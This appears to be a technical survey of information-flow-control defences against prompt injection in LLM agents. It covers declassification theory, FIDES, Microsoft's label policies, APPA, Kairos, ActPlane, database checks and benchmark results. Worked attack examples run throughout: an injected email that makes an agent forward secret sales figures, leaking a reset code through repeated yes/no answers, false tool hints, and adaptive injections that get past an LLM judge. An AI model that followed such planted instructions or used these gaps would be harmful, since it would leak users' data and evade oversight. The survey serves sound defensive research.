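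The same questions apply to endorsement. For instance, a company might trust a document only after checking its digital signature, which is a rule about when endorsement may happen. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* cautions that a signature establishes where a document came from, not whether it is safe or correct. Costa and colleagues also mention marking a document as trusted after a prompt injection detector has passed it. The label would then be only as reliable as the detector, and attackers who adapt to such detectors have repeatedly evaded them.

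### Delimited release

Sabelfeld and Myers, in *A Model for Delimited Information Release*, give a precise answer to the question of what a program may release. The programmer lists expressions e₁, …, eₙ whose values may become public. Sabelfeld and Myers call them escape hatches. Let M₁ and M₂ be two possible states of the data at the start, and let out(M) be the data after the program has run from state M. As in explicit secrecy, =_L means "the same in every public part". The program satisfies delimited release if, for every M₁ and M₂ from which it finishes,

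M₁ =_L M₂ and eᵢ(M₁) = eᵢ(M₂) for every i implies out(M₁) =_L out(M₂).

So if two sets of secrets give the same value for every listed expression, outsiders must not be able to tell them apart.

Suppose the only escape hatch is the average of two salaries. The definition permits a program that publishes this average, but forbids one that first overwrites the second salary with the first and then publishes the average. The forbidden program outputs 2 when the salaries are 2 and 3, and 3 when they are 3 and 2. The original average is 2.5 in both cases, so the definition requires the outputs to be the same.

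An agent could launder data in the same way. Suppose Priya lets the agent publish the average of the regional sales figures. A planted instruction could make the agent fill a copy of the spreadsheet with one region's figure and run the averaging tool on the copy. A policy that releases whatever the tool returns would then reveal that region's figure. Sabelfeld and Myers prevent this with a type checker that rejects any program that might change data before using it in a declassification. An orchestrator could similarly release the tool's result only if the tool had read Priya's original spreadsheet.

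Delimited release treats every listed expression as public, so a company cannot use it to let the agent reveal either of two secrets but not both. It also ignores how hard a secret is to work out from what is released. Sabelfeld and Sands show that if a program may release a one-to-one encoding of a secret, the definition also lets it release the secret itself. A rule that allowed an agent to publish an encrypted file could therefore permit it to publish the original text.

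### Robust declassification

Delimited release does not restrict who triggers a release. Robust declassification, which Steve Zdancewic and Andrew Myers introduced in 2001, addresses this. It requires that an active attacker, who changes untrusted data as well as watching, learn no more than a passive attacker, who only watches.

Let see(s, a) be what the attacker observes when the secret is s and the attack is a, and let a₀ stand for doing nothing. A program is robust if, for all secrets s₁ and s₂ and every attack a,

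see(s₁, a₀) = see(s₂, a₀) implies see(s₁, a) = see(s₂, a).

Kanniwadi and Myers (2026), in *Demystifying Information Flow Downgrading using the Real-Ideal Paradigm*, give a one-line program that breaks this rule:

`p := u * s`

Here p is public, s is secret, and u is an untrusted value that starts at zero. A passive attacker always sees zero, but an active attacker can set u to 1 and read the secret.

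The program `p := s` publishes the whole secret, but it is robust because the attacker cannot make it reveal anything more. Similarly, robust declassification lets an agent publish Priya's figures on the company's website if Alex ordered this and no outsider could influence the decision. It forbids the agent from forwarding her message at the stranger's emailed request. The definition does not test whether publishing the figures was wise, so Sabelfeld and Myers suggest combining it with delimited release.

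When people who share data disagree about whom to trust, robust declassification protects each of them separately. Nobody whom Priya distrusts may influence the release of her secrets, even if Alex trusts that person.

### Nonmalleable information flow

Once a system endorses outside data, that data is allowed to influence later releases, so endorsement can undo the protection against such influence. *Nonmalleable Information Flow Control* (Cecchetti, Myers and Arden, 2017) therefore restricts endorsement as well as declassification.

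Their main example is a sealed-bid auction between Alice and Bob. Both bids carry a label that keeps them secret until Alice and Bob agree to release them. Bob may not read Alice's bid, but the labels let his program compute with it, because the result is just as secret. He submits

`bob_bid := alice_bid + 1`

and wins with the lowest possible winning bid. The auctioneer's mistake is to endorse this value as Bob's own choice, when Bob could not have known it.

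The remedy, transparent endorsement, allows a system to endorse data only if the data's writers could read it, so the set of writers W must be contained in the set of readers S. In the faulty auction, Bob writes his bid but may not read it, so the auctioneer must refuse to endorse it. If the labels are made less secret so that each bidder may read their own bid, the auctioneer can endorse both bids. The labels then also stop Bob's program from copying Alice's bid into his, because he may not read hers.

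Cecchetti and colleagues find the same flaw in a password checker that labels the visitor's guess as secret. Faulty code can pass the stored password as the guess, which lets in a visitor who doesn't know it. An agent that handles hidden variables by name could make this mistake by passing a stored one-time code to a tool meant to check whether the user knows it.

Nonmalleable information flow combines the restrictions on declassification and endorsement. Kanniwadi and Myers define it by what an attacker gains from mauling. An attacker mauls untrusted data by changing it in a way that depends on data the attacker cannot read. For every real attacker, there must be a weaker one who produces the same behaviour and learns the same information. Their definitions differ only in how weak the weaker attacker is.

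| Property | What the weaker attacker may do |
|---|---|
| Noninterference | Neither read nor change the program's data |
| Robust declassification | Read public data |
| Transparent endorsement | Replace untrusted data, without mauling |
| Nonmalleable information flow | Read public data and replace untrusted data, without mauling |

The auction fails the last test because no fixed bid lets Bob beat every possible bid of Alice's by exactly one. An auction that ignored the bids and always returned zero would pass. The 2017 definition rejects even this harmless auction, because it counts each endorsement as an event whether or not it affects the result.

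The stranger's email is a fixed text that does not depend on Priya's figures, so sending it is not mauling. Nonmalleable information flow, as Kanniwadi and Myers define it, therefore does not by itself stop a prompt injection. Robust declassification does stop one, because the weaker attacker in its definition cannot change any data.

Cecchetti and colleagues' programming language is stricter here. It allows a release only if both the data and the decision to release it are trusted, and it never lets a program lower the label of data that is both secret and untrusted.

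| Label | Example | Which part may come down? |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted, secret | Priya's figures | Secrecy |
| Untrusted, public | The stranger's email | Distrust |
| Untrusted, secret | A draft written after the agent has read both | Neither |

Under these rules, Alex could not approve any draft the basic agent loop produces after reading all three messages. Alex could still release the figures and assign the writing of the message to a subagent that has never seen the stranger's email.

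Kanniwadi and Myers also gave a computer-checked proof that any attack on a program that passes their type checker is equivalent to one that acts only where the program declassifies or endorses something. A reviewer can therefore concentrate on those places, which is a reason to keep them few. The proof concerns a small programming language without language models, but an orchestrator that lowers labels in only a few functions would be easier to review for a similar reason.

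### Microsoft's message policy

Microsoft has published a policy for sending messages to a channel in Teams, its workplace chat program, and describes it as enforcing robust declassification. The policy engine goes through these rules in order:

1. If the context is trusted, it allows the message.
2. If every member of the channel may already read the content, it allows the message.
3. Otherwise, it asks the user and lists the people who would gain access.

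A final rule denies the message, but it applies only if the engine fails to work out who would gain access. The engine fetches the list of members when the agent proposes the message, so the check covers people who recently joined.

The first rule is the only one that releases data without asking the user, and it applies only when no untrusted text has entered the context. The second rule gives nobody new access, so the engine lowers no label. The third rule departs from strict robust declassification because a planted instruction can cause the engine to ask the user, and if the user agrees, the attacker has influenced a release. Sabelfeld and Sands describe a weaker standard, qualified robustness, that lets outside data influence a release after someone has endorsed that data.

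Applied to email, the policy gives these results in Alex's mailbox if colleagues' mail counts as trusted and the stranger's does not.

| Messages read | Context label | Proposed message | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priya's and Marco's | {Alex}, trusted | Request that Marco wait | Allow |
| Priya's and Marco's | {Alex}, trusted | Sales figures to Marco | Allow, and the figures leak |
| All three | {Alex}, untrusted | Priya's message to the stranger | Ask Alex |
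| All three | {Alex}, untrusted | Request that Marco wait | Ask Alex |
| All three, with Marco copied on Priya's | {Alex, Marco}, untrusted | Sales figures to Marco | Allow |

The policy stops the injection unless Alex approves the message to the stranger. It also lets the agent send Marco the polite reply that simple tracking would block, if the agent has not yet opened the stranger's email. But the rule that allows this reply also lets the agent send the sales figures.

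Microsoft says in its account of the mailbox that the agent must not send the reply to Marco autonomously. The published Teams policy would prevent this only if some of the mail counted as untrusted. A company that wants to prevent the model's mistakes should therefore drop the first rule for sensitive data, or label colleagues' mail as untrusted. The agent would then have to ask Alex about the harmless reply too.

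The label "trusted" also does not specify whose trust it reflects. Marco's email prompted the agent to send Priya's figures, and Marco benefits from the release. Priya has not agreed to let him influence what happens to her figures, so the release is not robust from her point of view. If integrity labels were sets of writers, the policy could require that only people Priya trusts have influenced a release of her data.

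### Typed answers and a budget of bits

A system can also limit how much information it releases. In FIDES, the planner can require the quarantined model to answer in a fixed form, such as yes or no. Ordinary software enforces this by preventing the model from generating anything else. Costa and colleagues add the type of the answer to its label and order the types by how much information they can carry:

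yes/no ⊑ a choice from a fixed list ⊑ free text.

A yes/no answer about an outsider's email has the label ((untrusted, public), yes/no), which combines a security label with the answer's type. A policy can let this answer influence a consequential action but block free text with the same security label from doing so. A policy could also use the type to allow the release of a small amount of information about secret data.

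An answer with N possible values carries at most log₂ N bits.

| Form of the answer | Possible values | Most it can carry |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 2 | 1 bit |
| One of three planned tasks | 3 | About 1.6 bits |
| One of eight options | 8 | 3 bits |
| A six-digit code | 1,000,000 | About 19.9 bits |
| Free text of any length | No limit | No limit |

Suppose Alex's mailbox contains a six-digit password-reset code, and a policy lets the agent answer any yes/no question about the mail. An attacker can ask whether the code is at least 500,000, then halve the remaining range with each new question. Twenty answers are enough to find the code, because they distinguish 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 cases and there are only 1,000,000 possible codes. If each question has eight possible answers instead of two, seven questions are enough.

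Sabelfeld and Myers describe an attack that uses declassification to leak the balance of an electronic wallet. The shop's program may reveal only whether the wallet contains enough money for a purchase, but the attacker sets a series of prices so that each test reveals one more binary digit of the balance. Delimited release rejects the attack if the policy allows the program to declassify only the result of the test against the original price.

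The types in FIDES limit each answer, but they do not count answers. The join of two yes/no types is again yes/no, so the context label is the same after twenty answers as after one. Information adds up, while joining a label with itself leaves it unchanged. The orchestrator therefore needs a separate counter. If the answers in a run have N₁, …, N_k possible values, a budget of B bits requires

log₂ N₁ + … + log₂ N_k ≤ B.

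A budget of B bits can raise the attacker's chance of guessing the code in one attempt by a factor of at most 2ᴮ. With ten bits, a chance of one in a million can rise to at most about one in 977.

If the budget reset with each run, an agent could release ten bits of a secret today and the other ten tomorrow, just as the shop reveals a card number over several purchases. The counter therefore has to last as long as the secret does, and it has to cover all recipients together if they might share what they learn.

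The number of bits in an answer does not measure how much harm it can do. A single bit can reveal that sales beat the target, and a single untrusted bit can trigger a payment. The bit limit also covers only the typed answer. If a yes/no answer about an email triggers a calendar event, the sender still chooses the date and the participants.

Costa and colleagues left typed answers out of their AgentDojo tests because most of the benchmark's tasks did not need them. Their results therefore don't measure how many tasks typed answers would make possible or how well such answers withstand an attack.

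### Approval by a person

When Alex approves a message to someone who could not otherwise read its contents, Alex declassifies the data. If untrusted text prompted the message, Alex also endorses the decision to send it. An approval therefore needs the same limits as any other exception. It should cover one exact text and a named set of recipients. If the agent can change the text afterwards, it can send something Alex did not approve.

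The policy must also specify who can approve a release. Alex is allowed to read Priya's figures, but under a label that names owners, only Priya can remove her restriction. Microsoft's policy leaves the decision to the user who runs the agent, so it treats permission to read data as permission to release it.

The question in the published policy reads "Sending the message would declassify it to users with IDs", followed by the list. Alex won't recognize Marco from an ID, so the orchestrator has to translate the IDs into names. Microsoft notes that the dialog can also show which data came from an untrusted source and which would reach more people. In the mailbox example, the most useful information would be that the draft may draw on Priya's message and that Priya did not send that message to Marco.

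Many designers worry about approval fatigue, where people stop reading requests because they see too many. Microsoft writes that asking for approval of every consequential action "erodes vigilance", and Costa and colleagues warn of fatigue and of attackers who talk users into agreeing. Neither source measures how often this happens. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* lists human error among the causes of two of the eleven real attacks it analyses, but this isn't evidence that people pay less attention as requests accumulate.

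Even a constant error rate is a problem if an attacker can try repeatedly. Suppose, for illustration, that Alex wrongly approves 5% of harmful requests, independently each time. An attacker who triggers twenty harmful requests then succeeds at least once with probability 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%, and fatigue would make this worse. The orchestrator should therefore limit repeated requests from one run, much as it limits typed answers, and stop the run after a few refusals.

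### An agent that declares its output public

When an agent marks its own message as public and the policy accepts the mark, the agent has declassified the message. Such a policy lets the model release anything, at any time and through any tool.

Suppose an agent that has read only trusted mail mistakenly marks the sales figures as public. This violates delimited release, because nobody listed the figures as something the agent may reveal, but it doesn't violate robust declassification, because no attacker influenced the mistake. Microsoft's first rule also allows this leak, so in a trusted context Microsoft's policy gives no more protection against the model's mistakes than the agent's own declaration.

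The two policies differ once the agent has read the stranger's email. If the injected agent marks Priya's message as public and forwards it, the release also violates robust declassification, because the stranger caused it, and Cecchetti and colleagues' rule against releasing text that is both secret and untrusted. Microsoft's policy engine relies on the tracked label instead of the agent's marking and asks Alex.

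If a company listed "any text the agent calls public" as an escape hatch, delimited release would permit the forwarded message, but only because the list would then cover every secret the agent can read. It is safer to treat the declaration as a request. The orchestrator keeps the tracked label, and whoever decides whether to release the message considers the agent's claim that it is harmless along with other information.

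## Where the first labels come from and where the checks run

Enforced tracking does not rely on the agent's claims, but before a run someone must still label each source and state what each tool reads, writes and returns.

### Who supplies the first labels

| Origin of the label | Example | Who can make it false |
|---|---|---|
| Access list | Only Alex and Priya may open a document | Its owner, by sharing it too widely |
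| Repository visibility | Files in a private GitHub repository are private | A collaborator who saves a secret in a public repository |
| Authenticated sender | The mail server has verified that a message came from Marco's account | Someone who takes over the account |
| Hand-written wrapper | A function labels calendar entries as the agent reads them | The programmer, by overlooking a field |
| Tool annotation | A server marks a tool as having no contact with the outside world | The server's operator |
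| Operator's policy | A file lists the trusted and the secret folders | The operator, by forgetting a folder |

An outsider who can only send text has little influence over most of these labels. Insiders, programmers and tool server operators are more likely to get them wrong.

Access lists and repository visibility have an advantage over the other origins because the platform already uses them to decide who can open the data, so a mistake in them exposes the data even without an agent. A wrapper or annotation can be wrong even when the platform's permissions are right, and the agent may then leak data that those permissions would otherwise have protected.

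A verified address proves only which account sent a message. If Marco forwards a newsletter, the mail server may label the newsletter's text as trusted because his account sent the message.

Software can also look for private data itself when an app's developer has not marked the sensitive fields. *AOHP* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a modified version of Android that does this. It replaces each private value with a placeholder such as `<home-address:uuid>` before the agent sees it, and a trusted program fills in the real value later if the policy permits. A value that neither the developer nor the detection rules have marked reaches the agent as plain text.

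### Labels from GitHub's server

Microsoft worked with GitHub to add labels to the results of GitHub's MCP server. An orchestrator has to request them with a setting. The server puts them in a metadata field that other orchestrators can ignore, so existing products keep working but gain no protection.

pkg.go.dev's *ifc* (2026), a reference page for the labelling code, dates one version to 18 May 2026. Later versions cover more kinds of results. The current rules on pkg.go.dev include these:

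| Result | Integrity | Confidentiality |
|---|---|---|
| File in a public repository | Untrusted, because outsiders can contribute text | Public |
| File in a private repository | Trusted, because only collaborators can change it | Private |
| Issue | Untrusted | Same as the repository |
| Log of an automated run | Untrusted, because it may repeat outside text | Same as the repository |
| List of collaborators | Trusted | Private, even for a public repository |
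| Security alert | Untrusted, because it may quote an attacker's code | Private, even for a public repository |

These rules label each text by an assumption about who could have written it, not by a judgement of the text itself. The assumption fails when a collaborator copies an outside library into a private repository, because the server then labels text by strangers as trusted. Microsoft's account of the prototype also describes issues in private repositories as trusted, whereas the reference page lists all issues as untrusted. Treating all issues as untrusted is safer, since a collaborator can paste a customer's email into one.

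A search can return items from several repositories, but the server gives the whole result one label. If any item comes from a private repository, the result is labeled private. According to the reference page, this is because the agent receives the items as a single block and can then copy them anywhere together. An empty result is labeled public, although it can reveal that no private repository contains a match.

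The "private" label does not list the permitted readers, so the orchestrator has to look them up through GitHub when data is about to leave. If it only compares labels, it may let the agent copy text from one private repository to another with different collaborators.

### Copilot CLI and the Agent Framework

GitHub Copilot CLI, a coding agent that runs in a terminal, can use these labels. When an experimental setting is on, it updates a context label after every tool result and attaches that label to each call. It enforces built-in policies for selected tools from GitHub's server. Microsoft says this feature does not yet cover all of that server's tools or support other MCP servers, so it would not protect Alex's mailbox.

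Microsoft's Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents, has a broader version that works with tools the developer defines. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced it in May. The module is still experimental and works only in Python, but Microsoft plans a .NET version.

A developer can label each item that a tool returns or give all of a tool's results the same integrity label. Otherwise, the module can derive a result's label from the tool's inputs. The developer also limits when tools that take actions can run. For example, the developer can block a tool that writes files from running in an untrusted context, and block one that posts public comments from running once the agent has read private data. By default, the module hides untrusted results from the main model and lets a quarantined model process them.

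Its confidentiality labels are levels (public, private and user identity) rather than sets of readers, so a policy cannot distinguish the thank-you note to Priya from the leak to Marco.

At launch, Microsoft described an unlabelled tool's output as trusted and public. Its documentation now gives the default as untrusted and public and describes this as failing closed, which is true only for integrity. If a developer forgets to label a tool that reads private files, the module treats the files as public and may let the agent post them. A developer can prevent this by changing the default confidentiality to private, but the module will then block more calls.

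The module also has a dry-run setting that tracks labels without blocking anything. A company can use it to see how often its policies would interrupt ordinary work before it enforces them. A dry run will not reveal a secret source labelled as public, because the policy allows data from that source to be sent.

### A gateway for unlabelled servers

Most servers don't supply these labels, so Microsoft has published the code of an experimental gateway, a program that sits between the orchestrator and ordinary MCP servers. It adds labels to results and supplies the policies for tool calls. Unlike the Agent Framework module, it can use lists of readers. It can also query a server for facts that a policy needs, such as the current members of a Teams channel.

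To add a server, someone has to do three things for each tool:

1. Describe the structure of its results, so that code can label their parts.
2. Write a function that derives the result's labels from the call's arguments and the sources used.
3. Write a policy for the tool or choose a ready-made one.

Microsoft has done this for selected tools in its own Work IQ servers, which give agents access to workplace data such as mail and Teams messages. The work is hard to extend to tens of thousands of tools. It also has to be redone when a server's operator changes what a tool reads, because the gateway receives the tool's results but has no access to its code.

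### Labels inferred from tool hints

Microsoft suggests an easier method that uses the hints MCP servers already supply. The policy engine always allows a read-only tool with no outside contact. It allows a read-only tool with outside contact only if all its arguments are public, because even a web search can reveal its search terms. For a destructive tool, it can always ask a person.

The labels on results follow equally cautious rules. The code treats every argument as a possible influence on the result. It also marks results as untrusted if the tool has outside contact, and as private if the tool requires a login. A tool that reads files on Alex's own computer needs a separate rule because it requires no login.

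These labels are cautious only if the hints are true.

| False hint | Effect |
|---|---|
| A tool that uploads data has no outside contact | The engine lets secret arguments through |
| A tool that fetches web pages has no outside contact | The engine may treat an attacker's text as trusted |
| A tool that deletes files is read-only and non-destructive | The engine lets the agent delete files without asking |
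| A purely local tool has outside contact | The engine blocks harmless calls or marks their results as untrusted |

The PDF converter that secretly uploads files shows how the first error could occur. If its server marked it as read-only with no outside contact, the policy engine would allow the agent to convert Priya's sales figures. The orchestrator would have tracked her restriction correctly up to that call, but the restriction would not block it, because the rule for such tools does not check the arguments' labels.

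### APPA: labels that are still unknown

A missing label need not become a guess. Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026), in *APPA*, record it as unknown and postpone the question until a policy needs the answer. Their context label has two parts, the join L of all known labels and a set U of sources that still lack one. Combining two such labels gives

(L₁, U₁) ⊔ (L₂, U₂) = (L₁ ⊔ L₂, U₁ ∪ U₂).

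Suppose the agent reads Priya's message and then uses an unlabelled notes tool. The label is now ({Alex, Priya}, trusted), with the notes tool in the set of unknown sources. The agent can continue with any action whose policy doesn't depend on the missing label. If it tries to email Priya, APPA must check whether she may read the notes. A trusted function called a cast then assigns the notes a label. If no cast applies, APPA blocks the email.

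Each cast has a limit on how lenient a label it can assign, so a company could prevent a cast from ever marking notes as public. Kravchenko and colleagues proved that a cast cannot loosen restrictions that are already known. They also proved that postponing a label never allows a call that complete labelling would block, provided the cast's label is at least as strict as the correct one. This second guarantee no longer holds if the cast's label is too lenient, so someone still has to get the label right.

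APPA also checks each call against the label the agent would have afterwards, which matters for tools that read and send data in one step. In one test, a tool reads a confidential ledger and emails it to an outsider. A policy engine that checks only the context label before the call allows it, because nothing confidential has been read yet. APPA adds the tool's declared source to the label first, so it blocks the call. APPA checks again using the actual result before passing it to the model, but by then a tool with a false declaration may already have sent the email.

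When APPA blocks a call, it lists possible remedies, such as obtaining approval for that exact call or reading the data in a separate branch. The branch can return an ordinary value with its label, and the main agent must then accept any restrictions the label adds. Or it can return a value in a form fixed in advance, such as a number or a choice from a list, whose label the company's policy sets.

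The researchers tested APPA with three models on AgentThreatBench, which has 24 tasks, and on 20 office scenarios of their own. No attack succeeded in 1,320 runs. The agents completed 64.2% to 76.7% of the AgentThreatBench tasks, depending on the model and prompt, and 87% to 91% of the office tasks. When the researchers removed the list of remedies for one model, it completed only 35.0% of the office tasks, so the remedies accounted for much of this performance.

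Two versions of Microsoft's Agent Framework module completed 36% to 46% of the office tasks, and 26% to 35% of attacks on them succeeded. But Kravchenko and colleagues wrote the policies for both sides of the comparison, and those for Microsoft's module left out the scenarios' rules about exact recipients and the order of steps. The results therefore reflect the policies as much as the software. The comparison also does not isolate how well APPA handles missing labels, and the results depend on accurate descriptions of the tools.

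### Kairos: a record of what the agent has read

Labels inside an orchestrator cover only the tool calls that pass through it. *KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) instead places the check around the whole agent. The agent runs in a small virtual machine, and a monitor outside it examines every file operation and network request that crosses the boundary, whether it came from a tool call or a script the agent wrote.

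The operator writes a policy that lists the trusted sources, the sensitive data and the data each destination may receive. Everything else counts as untrusted and public. The monitor then keeps two records as the agent reads: values from trusted sources and values from sensitive ones. When the agent tries to act, the monitor works through these steps:

1. If a rule forbids the action, the monitor refuses it.
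2. If the values that steer the action, such as a recipient or a command, appear in the trusted record, and the destination may receive any sensitive values found in the data, the monitor allows it.
3. Otherwise, the monitor refers the action to a person or a language model.

The monitor can often postpone the third step. In an example by Hempel and colleagues, a planted guide makes the agent install a script that runs whenever the agent saves code to the repository's history. The script may be legitimate, so the monitor keeps it in a temporary copy of the files and lets the agent continue. When the script runs and tries to send out a private key, the monitor blocks the attempt. The attempt reveals the script's purpose, so the monitor discards the script before it reaches the real repository.

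The records work by matching text. To recognise a trusted value, the monitor ignores capitalisation and spaces but otherwise requires an exact match. Missing a trusted value only causes an extra referral, but missing a sensitive one is worse because the monitor may release it. If the agent turns Priya's figures into the phrase "sales rose by almost a fifth", none of the original numbers remain to match. The monitor also cannot distinguish an attacker's value from an identical trusted one.

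On AgentDojo, Kairos reduced the attack success rate from 47.0% to 2.7%, with one instance of GPT-4.1 as the agent and another judging the actions Kairos referred to it. When there was no attack, the agent completed 85.1% of tasks with Kairos and 82.7% without it. When Kairos refused every action it would otherwise have referred, the completion rate fell to 42.7% and the attack success rate hardly changed. Using the judge instead of refusing these actions therefore roughly doubled task completion without a measurable loss of security.

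Its judgement was less reliable against adaptive attacks. On AutoDojo, where an attacker rewrites each injection over six rounds, 8.8% of attacks succeeded, compared with 52.4% without a defence. In the attacks that still succeeded, the user had told the agent to follow a document, and the judge accepted the attacker's text as part of those instructions.

The benchmarks simulate their tools in memory, so the researchers connected the monitor to the simulated calls instead of the virtual machine's boundary. The results support the policy and the judge, but they do not show how well the monitor catches actions by real scripts.

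### ActPlane: checks in the operating system

An agent might request to run `build.sh`, a script that reads a file of passwords and starts another program that contacts a website. The orchestrator may see only the request to run the script. *ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) puts the check in the operating system's kernel, where all these steps are visible.

ActPlane attaches labels to processes (running programs), files and network addresses. A process that reads a labelled file acquires the file's label, passes it to any program it starts and adds it to any file it writes. A rule can prevent every process with that label from connecting to the network. ActPlane can deny an operation before it happens or kill the process afterwards, but only denial is suitable for stopping a leak.

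The evaluation used 38 rules from real coding projects, such as running the tests before saving a change. An AI coding agent generated 190 scenarios from these rules, 114 with a violation and 76 without. A language model judged each result, counting it as correct if the tested agent ended up complying without a wrongful interruption.

| Safeguard | Correct results | Violations corrected, out of 114 | Harmless runs disrupted, out of 76 |
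|---|---|---|---|
| FIDES | 48.9% | 41 | 24 |
| ActPlane without explanations | 53.7% | 27 | 1 |
| ActPlane | 75.8% | 86 | 18 |

FIDES did almost as well as ActPlane when the agent broke a rule directly through a tool call, but missed nearly all violations hidden behind a harmless-looking command. The two ActPlane versions detected about the same share of violations, but only the full version showed the agent which rule it had broken and how to comply. The test favours ActPlane because many of the rules concern the order of commands, while FIDES tracks the flow of data. In separate speed tests, ActPlane slowed work by 1.9% to 8.4%.

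The kernel can track which process read a file, but not what the text means. If Alex's agent fetches all its mail from one server, ActPlane can label that server as a source but cannot distinguish Priya's message from the canteen menu. The label then stays on the agent's process, which creates the same label creep as in an orchestrator. The agent must also send its conversation to the company that runs the model. A rule against sending secrets over the network therefore needs an exception for that company, and the kernel cannot determine which secrets influenced the reply.

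### Data Flow Control: checks in the database

Unlike the kernel or the orchestrator, a database can track which rows contributed to each row of an answer. An orchestrator has access only to a query and its result, so it usually has to give the whole result the label of the strictest table. *Data Flow Control* (Summers, 2026) uses the database's row-level information to enforce rules about how an agent may combine and release data.

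In one example, an agent prepares a tax return by copying receipts into a table of expenses. The law lets the user deduct at most half the cost of a meal. A program called Passant rewrites the agent's query so that the database checks each receipt's category and the proposed deduction while running the query. If the agent tries to deduct the full cost of a meal, the database leaves that row out. Other rules can require each expense to come from a real receipt or keep one customer's records out of an answer for another customer.

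Recording the full origin of every row can make a query up to 10,000 times slower. Passant avoids this by building the check into the query, which added almost no time on five database systems. Someone still has to write the rules and identify the sensitive tables.

Each check covers a single query, so it can miss what several answers reveal together. *Agentic Data Environments* (Ang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an agent asks for a department's total travel costs, and then for the same total excluding one employee. A rule that permits only totals allows both queries, but subtracting one answer from the other reveals that employee's costs.

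The database also cannot trace the data once the agent has the answer. If the model rewrites a table of figures as a sentence, the new text has no rows to trace. Ang and colleagues say that tracking information through such summaries is an open problem. Checks below the agent can therefore supply information about scripts and queries that an orchestrator lacks, but they do not show which data a model's paraphrase draws on.

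### One wrong label

Suppose a file tool returns Priya's sales figures with the label "public" because someone left the finance folder off the list of private folders. The agent then tries to post the figures on a public website. It may be making a mistake after reading only trusted data, or it may be following instructions in the stranger's email.

Tracking a wrong label does not correct it. A check catches the mistake only if it has a second source of information about the folder. The policy that requires a trusted decision can still stop the injected post, but not because the figures are secret.

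| Where the check runs | The agent's own mistake | The stranger's instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Policy based only on declarations | Not caught | Not caught |
| Orchestrator that tracks labels | Not caught | Blocked if posting requires a trusted decision |
| Gateway that accepts the tool's label | Not caught | Blocked if posting requires a trusted decision |
| Gateway that looks up the folder's access list | Caught, because the list names only Alex and Priya | Caught for the same reason |
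| Operating-system monitor without a rule for the folder | Not caught | Not caught |
| Operating-system monitor with its own rule that the folder is secret | Caught, if the monitor can follow the data from the file to the network connection | Caught under the same condition |

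## Measured security, task completion and need for approval

Researchers test a safeguard by counting the attacks that succeed and the tasks the agent completes. Some also count how often the agent would have to ask a person for approval. The results depend on the model, the attacks and the source labels, so a low attack success rate in one test may not carry over to another.

### FIDES with and without policy checks

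Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo's 97 user tasks and 36 injection tasks. The attacker knew the agent's tools and planted instructions to call them. Most runs used GPT-4o and some used o1, an early OpenAI reasoning model, both of which are now old.

Without policy checks, AgentDojo's code counted 160 successful attacks on the basic agent loop. The researchers reviewed these runs by hand and confirmed 152 of them. FIDES without checks let through 21 attacks, because its planner sometimes revealed hidden text and nothing then stopped it from following any instructions in it. Tool Filter, a simpler defence in which the model discards unneeded tools before it starts, let through 20. With checks on, no attack succeeded against the basic loop or FIDES.

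That zero also comes from the manual review. AgentDojo's code counted three successful attacks against FIDES with checks on, but the researchers discounted all three. They discounted a success if the policy engine had blocked the call, if the policy allowed the action, or if the planted text had only changed the wording of an output. The zero therefore means that no attack broke the policies, though the stranger's email could still corrupt a summary of Alex's inbox.

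The checks prevented the agents from completing many harmless tasks. These are the shares completed with GPT-4o when there was no attack:

| Setting | Basic loop, no checks | Basic loop, checks | FIDES, no checks | FIDES, checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office workspace | 75.0% | 37.0% | 63.5% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 50.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 65.0% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 63.8% | 47.6% |

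Averaged over the four settings, FIDES with checks completed 50.0% of tasks, about 8 percentage points more than the basic loop with checks. Costa and colleagues emphasise this gain. But a company that currently runs an agent without protection would compare FIDES with the unprotected loop, which completed 84.3% of tasks, about 34 points more.

Some of the loss in task completion is intended, because many banking tasks tell the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, and the policy is supposed to block that. Other losses came from model mistakes, as in one Slack task where the planner made its context untrusted by fetching a list of channels it did not need. In the travel setting, the policy allowed many tools to run in an untrusted context, so the checks did not reduce the basic loop's task completion, but GPT-4o often mishandled FIDES's variables. With o1, FIDES completed 68%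 of the travel tasks, up from 41% with GPT-4o, and its average lead over the basic loop with checks grew to 16 points.

### The labels behind the zero

AgentDojo's data has no labels, so the researchers had to supply them. They marked a field as untrusted if at least one injection task targeted it. For instance, if any attack used an email's body, they marked all email bodies as untrusted. The untrusted labels therefore covered every place where an attack could appear.

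A company cannot label its data this way, because it does not know where attackers will plant text. If it wrongly marks a field as trusted, text planted there does not raise the context label, and the trusted-action policy allows the call that follows. The FIDES test shows that the checks work when labels are right, but it does not measure how often real labels would be right. It may also overstate task completion, because a cautious company would probably mark as untrusted some fields that no attack in AgentDojo uses.

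A policy can also fail to check a path that data takes. Kravchenko and colleagues, who developed APPA, built two safeguards from the FIDES mechanisms in Microsoft's Agent Framework and ran them on AgentThreatBench with GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.7 Flash. Under ordinary prompts, at most 3.3% of attacks succeeded. When the prompt encouraged the model to follow instructions it found in data, between 5.0% and 30.8% succeeded. With the simpler safeguard, all 103 successful attacks under that prompt went through the agent's memory, because the policy did not check data passing from memory to the user. The researchers wrote the policies themselves, so these rates do not describe FIDES in general.

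### CaMeL on AgentDojo

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), a survey, summarises CaMeL's own evaluation favourably, reporting that CaMeL eliminated nearly all of AgentDojo's attacks while completing a comparable share of tasks. Garby and colleagues describe the two attacks that succeeded. In one, the user had asked the agent to make a payment according to a document that the attacker had written. CaMeL's designers do not count this as an attack their system should stop. In the other, the agent quoted hotel reviews word for word, and the quotation happened to contain the text that AgentDojo's code checks for.

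Garby and colleagues also ran CaMeL themselves on the 16 banking tasks, three times each, with and without its security policies. They paired every task with nine attacks, though some of these runs did not finish.

| CaMeL on banking tasks | Completed with GPT-5.2 | Completed with MiMo-v2.5 | Successful attacks, both models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without policies | 66.7% | 70.8% | 5 of 622 |
| With policies | 37.5% | 37.5% | 0 of 588 |

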